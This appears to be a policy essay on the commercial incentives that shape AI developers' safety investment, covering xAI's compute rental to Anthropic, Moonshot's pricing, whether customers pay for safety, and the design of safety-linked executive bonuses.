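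**xAI**'s owner, SpaceX, earns money from one of xAI's rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after early 2027. While the deal lasts, SpaceX benefits from Anthropic's growth, which should reduce the pressure on xAI to beat its competitors.

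xAI's deal to rent chips to Anthropic complicates any account of its compute. If xAI promised a share of "all compute" for safety, it would have to say whether that includes the rented chips. An auditor should exclude them, since xAI does not decide how they are used. SpaceX also sells launches and satellite services to the US government, so a serious AI accident could damage much more valuable contracts. That gives xAI a reason to monitor incidents promptly, but less reason to fund slow research whose absence those customers would never notice.

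Moonshot, a Beijing company, competes on price. It sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers who choose a model because it is cheap are unlikely to pay more for safety research. Yeni Şafak also lists Moonshot among developers whose models are free to download. These developers can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers, and any harm is harder to trace back to them. Checks before release therefore matter more than usual, but delays hurt a company trying to keep up with better-funded rivals.

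Outside checks on Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, would probably have to come from the state. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". Charities operate under Communist Party leadership, and foreign donors face strict controls. The main safety institutions are part of the government or depend on it, and they also have other goals, such as building more capable models. Moonshot has a strong incentive to satisfy official tests, but a much weaker one to fund safety work the state has not asked for.

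Open release could in theory reduce racing. Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated, provided all of them published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. Moonshot's releases don't meet that condition as long as its leading American rivals keep their methods secret.

### Whether safety sells

Supporters of voluntary monitoring can reply that a safer company will also earn more. Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward reliable and safe AI, according to Dagens PS. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a failure could expose an AI company to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and the loss of business customers' trust. Those risks grow as models start to write code and act on a customer's behalf.

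Avoiding an incident can save a developer a lot of money. If an incident stopped Anthropic's training, research and internal use for 11 days, as long as OpenAI's pause in September, the idle chips would cost about $360 million at the company's rate of spending in the first half of 2026. That is about as much as its estimated spending on safety compute for the whole half-year. The real cost would probably be lower because the company could use some of the chips for other work, but it might also lose customers.

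Safety can also help a company recruit. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, as did Vallone in early 2026. Researchers with several job offers can choose an employer that gives them compute for safety work. This gives a company a reason to keep its promises to staff, who can tell much more easily than customers when it breaks them.

It is harder to tell whether customers pay for safety. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak. Many customers evidently pay extra for Claude, but these figures don't show whether they do so for safety or for another reason, such as better code.

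Business customers also want particular kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that keeps client data private and doesn't delete files. It has no special reason to pay for research into whether a much more capable model might deceive its developer, because the bank would get only a tiny part of the benefit. Commercial demand may therefore produce good monitoring of everyday failures but very little of the work that safety commitments are supposed to protect.

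Some customers want fewer restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was still in court in November. Government contracts brought in less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but the company warned that the consequences could also affect its commercial customers.

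Enforcing its rules also costs Anthropic sales. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of $33.2 billion. Not all of those customers were dangerous, and some were probably rival labs copying Claude's answers, which the company has its own reasons to remove. Even so, it earns money from such customers while it investigates them, so a quicker investigation would reduce its income.

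In its filing, Anthropic describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear and warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. Investors seem to share that worry, since AI shares fell sharply when Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

### Paying executives for safety

A board can change what its executives gain from a launch, even if it can't change the market. Microsoft has tried this with cybersecurity. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into email accounts that it hosted for US officials, and a government review board later criticised the company's security culture. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus.

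Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, which came to $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to about $79 million, most of it in stock. The arrangement made security part of every executive's annual review, which may have mattered more than the money. But an executive paid mostly in stock still gains far more from a rise in the share price than from a good security score.

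Such a bonus would matter little to founders. Anthropic's seven founders together own shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 1 percent change in the share price would change the value of the average founder's stake by about $210 million. Safety-linked pay is more likely to influence managers below them, such as Harrow's head of research.

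He loses $1 million on average by allowing another month of testing. To cancel that incentive, Harrow would have to offer him at least $1 million for doing the tests properly, and somebody would have to judge whether he had. It would be simpler to abolish the bonus for launching on time.

Safety bonuses also distort safety work itself. Suppose Harrow pays its safety managers $10,000 for every open finding their teams fix. If a team can fix either 20 minor faults or one serious weakness in a quarter, its manager earns $200,000 for the minor faults and $10,000 for the serious weakness. Weighting findings by severity would help, but managers would then argue about the ratings. A bonus for having few incidents is worse, because the easiest way to earn it is to stop looking for incidents. Holmström and Milgrom described the same problems, but here the measurable parts of safety draw effort away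 from the rest.

A board committee could instead decide the bonus at the end of the year, after hearing from internal auditors. Managers would find its judgement harder to game than a formula, though directors friendly with management might be generous. Paying part of the bonus years later would also help, since a neglected weakness may take that long to cause harm. British regulators have required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them.

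The board should also penalise managers less for an incident that the company catches itself than for one that an outsider discovers. Otherwise managers lose money by reporting problems promptly. Under this rule, OpenAI's managers would lose a lot over the July attack, which the company did not catch, but little over the September breach, which it caught itself.
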